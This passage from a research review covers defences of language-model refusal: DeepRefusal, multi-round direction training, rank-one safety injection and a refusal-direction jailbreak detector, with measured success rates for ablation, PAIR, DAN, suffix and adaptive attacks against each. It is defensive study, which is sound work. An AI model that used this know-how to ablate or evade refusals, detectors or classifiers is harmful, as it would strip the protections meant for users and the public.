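Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal on five models with six kinds of jailbreak prompt, and re-optimized three of them against each trained model. The attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time on average, compared with 28.4% for the untreated models, though PAIR still succeeded 26% of the time on Gemma-2-9B. DeepRefusal also reduced answers to harmless prompts by more than Xie and colleagues' results suggest. On average, the models answered 60% of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, down from 92%.

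The trained models still relied partly on single directions. With the difference in means ablated, the trained Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 16% of requests. With a direction found by gradient search ablated, it gave them to 37.5%. Both figures were above 90% for the model without this training.

Coalson and Hong's own method finds a refusal direction, trains the model to refuse without it, then finds another and trains with both removed, continuing for ten rounds. Ablating all ten directions from the resulting Llama-3-8B produced harmful answers to only 1% of requests. In a comparison model trained with only the newest direction removed each round, ablating all ten produced harmful answers 97% of the time. Training can therefore create backup ways to refuse, but only if it removes all the earlier directions at once. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, and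 the models answered 80% of the XSTest prompts.

This Llama-3 model still gave harmful answers more than 83% of the time when its answer began with a compliant phrase, because the method includes no training on harmful openings. This result agrees with the split that Xie and colleagues found between the two weaknesses.

When given 7,200 randomly altered versions of each request, Llama-2-7B answered at least one version harmfully for 98% of requests, compared with 24% when trained with DeepRefusal and 14% when trained with the ten-round method. Because the text changed each time, these results don't isolate the effect of sampling.

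Yu and colleagues' method has done worse in other groups' tests. Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce its results. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models with it, and five scored below their untreated versions on a combined measure of harm, answer quality and general knowledge. Most of the attacks in that comparison edited the weights, so it is less informative about jailbreak prompts. Brugere and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction while the model continues to refuse harmful ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rival method reduced the average harm score after ablation from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

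Training on more varied refusal openings is a simpler change that might also help. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that it can spread refusal over more directions and make ablation less effective. If so, part of refusal's vulnerability to ablation comes from the stock phrases in refusal data rather than from the training method.

### Making the direction stronger

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthened the refusal direction with a permanent edit and no training. They calculate $r$ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then change every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

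$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, \bar{w}^{\top}$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method is called rank-one safety injection because the added matrix has rank one. For an input $x$, it adds $\alpha(\bar{w}\cdot x)\,r$ to the matrix's output. The factor $\bar{w}\cdot x$ is the average entry of the original output $Wx$, which doesn't measure how harmful the input is.

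The edit nevertheless raised refusals of plain harmful requests in all nine chat models tested, for example from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.8% to 1.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Compliance with everyday instructions changed by no more than 2 percentage points in seven of the nine models, but this is an easy test because few such instructions resemble harmful requests. All the tests used greedy decoding and fixed prompts, so they don't cover sampling or an attacker who adapts their prompts.

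In models deliberately trained not to refuse, this approach can increase refusal of plain harmful requests but leave the models vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. Abu Shairah and colleagues found a usable refusal direction in such models by temporarily instructing them to refuse. After the edit, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B refused every plain harmful request, up from 65.8%, but DAN jailbreak prompts still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

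A second method repairs refusals that weaken when a developer fine-tunes a chat model on harmless specialist text. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the refusal direction from the model before fine-tuning and write it into one layer of the fine-tuned model. With $r$ at length 1 and a strength $a$, that layer's output $h$ becomes

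$$h' = h + a\,(r \cdot \Pi h)\,r$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts. The push therefore depends on how much of the signal is already there. The table gives attack success before and after the edit. "Altered decoding" means that the attacker changes the sampling settings, as Huang and colleagues did.

| Fine-tuned model | Adversarial suffix | Altered decoding | Harmful requests in its field |
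|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 31.0%, 6.0% | 18.4%, 9.6% | 28.8%, 11.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 66.0%, 43.0% | 29.6%, 23.2% | 17.0%, 6.5% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62.0%, 47.0% | 29.0%, 29.0% | 8.5%, 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 36.0%, 0.0% | 9.4%, 5.6% | 20.0%, 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66.0%, 1.0% | 49.2%, 16.0% | 71.8%, 7.0% |

The gains were large in Gemma and inconsistent in Llama. On 1,000 everyday instructions, the edit raised over-refusal by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 7.5 points for rank-one safety injection. This difference would be expected if a push that scales with the harm signal has little effect on most harmless requests. Chhabra and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and tuned their own method's strength for each model.

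### Why a stronger thin control also works

Refusal can depend on a single direction and still be hard to suppress. As in the earlier example of less common languages, amplifying a faint signal along that direction can lift a harmful request over the threshold for refusal and leave a harmless one below it. A jailbreak prompt then has to suppress the signal much further to prevent refusal.

In the role-play experiments, the requests that the models still refused had kept only about two to three times as much of the signal as those they answered. This suggests that doubling or tripling the signal could be enough to make the models refuse many of the requests they had answered. It would not help with a request whose signal is no higher than a harmless one's, which may be why DAN prompts still worked so well after the edit.

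In the medical version of Llama-2, Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning had reduced one layer's output along the refusal direction by about a quarter. Almost none of this reduction came from changes to the layer's own weights. Earlier layers were passing it a weaker signal, and the edit compensated by amplifying that signal.

The success of strengthening the refusal signal is therefore compatible with the thin-control account, but it suggests that some refusals fail because the signal is too weak, not because it lies along only one direction. Strengthening doesn't protect against someone who can ablate the direction, because ablation removes the whole component, whatever its size.

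### Testing against someone who knows the defence

A defence can look much better against an attack built for the original model than against one built for the defended model. Xie and colleagues got no harmful answers from the DeepRefusal version of Llama-2-7B when they ablated the original model's refusal direction, but they got harmful answers 36.9% of the time when they ablated a new direction calculated from the DeepRefusal version. For a version with circuit breakers, the rate rose from 7.9% with the original direction to 66.0% with the new one.

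Training moves the weak point, so a test that targets the old weak point mostly measures how far it has moved. An attacker needs only one method that works and can search for it knowing what the defence is. *Fool's Gold* (2026) gives another example, a defence that plants a decoy so that attackers remove the wrong direction. Estimating the direction again on the defended model brought attack success back to 65%.

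Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, showed that an attacker who knew how JBShield worked could defeat this detector, which spots jailbreak prompts from directions inside the model. They then built a replacement for Llama-3-8B. It measures the cosine between the stream and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five token positions, which gives a list $f$ of 15 numbers. It compares the list with those of ordinary prompts using the Mahalanobis distance:

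$$d = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average list for a group of prompts, and $\Sigma$ describes how the 15 numbers usually vary together, so an unusual combination counts for more than a common one. The detector calculates a prompt's distance $d$ from the harmless group and from the plainly harmful group, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. It doesn't flag plainly harmful requests, presumably because the model itself should refuse them.

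With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the new detector caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had optimized against JBShield. It also caught every prompt from five of nine standard attacks, but only 88% of ordinary adversarial suffixes and 58% of PAIR prompts. JBShield, which used examples of each attack, did better on both.

Derya and Sunar then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took about 13 times as many optimization steps as the attack on JBShield. In their measurements, harmless prompts have a higher component along the refusal direction than harmful ones, the reverse of the usual convention. A prompt needs a high component along this direction to evade the detector, but getting an answer required pushing the model's state away from it. The test had only 100 requests, so the true success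 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. They tested one model, and their informed attacks only tried to make prompts resemble harmless ones, although the detector also passes prompts that resemble plainly harmful ones.

### Filters outside the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also use a separate classifier to check the request (an input classifier) or the answer (an output classifier). Either can block a reply that the model would otherwise give. Derya and Sunar point out that such classifiers, including Llama Guard, can miss meaningless suffixes because they rely on the surface of the text. An output classifier has an advantage because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful material, however well it was hidden in the request. An answer in code or an unfamiliar language could still get past it.

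How much a classifier that filters answers helps depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the model. Suppose the model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 10% of harmful answers. Then 0.5% of harmful requests get through if the failures are independent, but 5% do if the classifier misses every harmful answer the model gives. Refusal-gated decoding also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it only preserves refusals that the model would give under greedy decoding.

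Abu Shairah and colleagues describe their edit as a defence to use alongside external classifiers, not on its own. OpenAI also protects its public service with safeguards beyond refusal training, which the tests of GPT-6 Astra described earlier did not include. Those tests measure the model's own resistance, so an attack that works in them may still fail against the public service.

Brugere and colleagues note that companies that host their models can also limit how often someone sends requests, monitor use and withdraw access. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without these protections and test attacks against its refusals for as long as they like.
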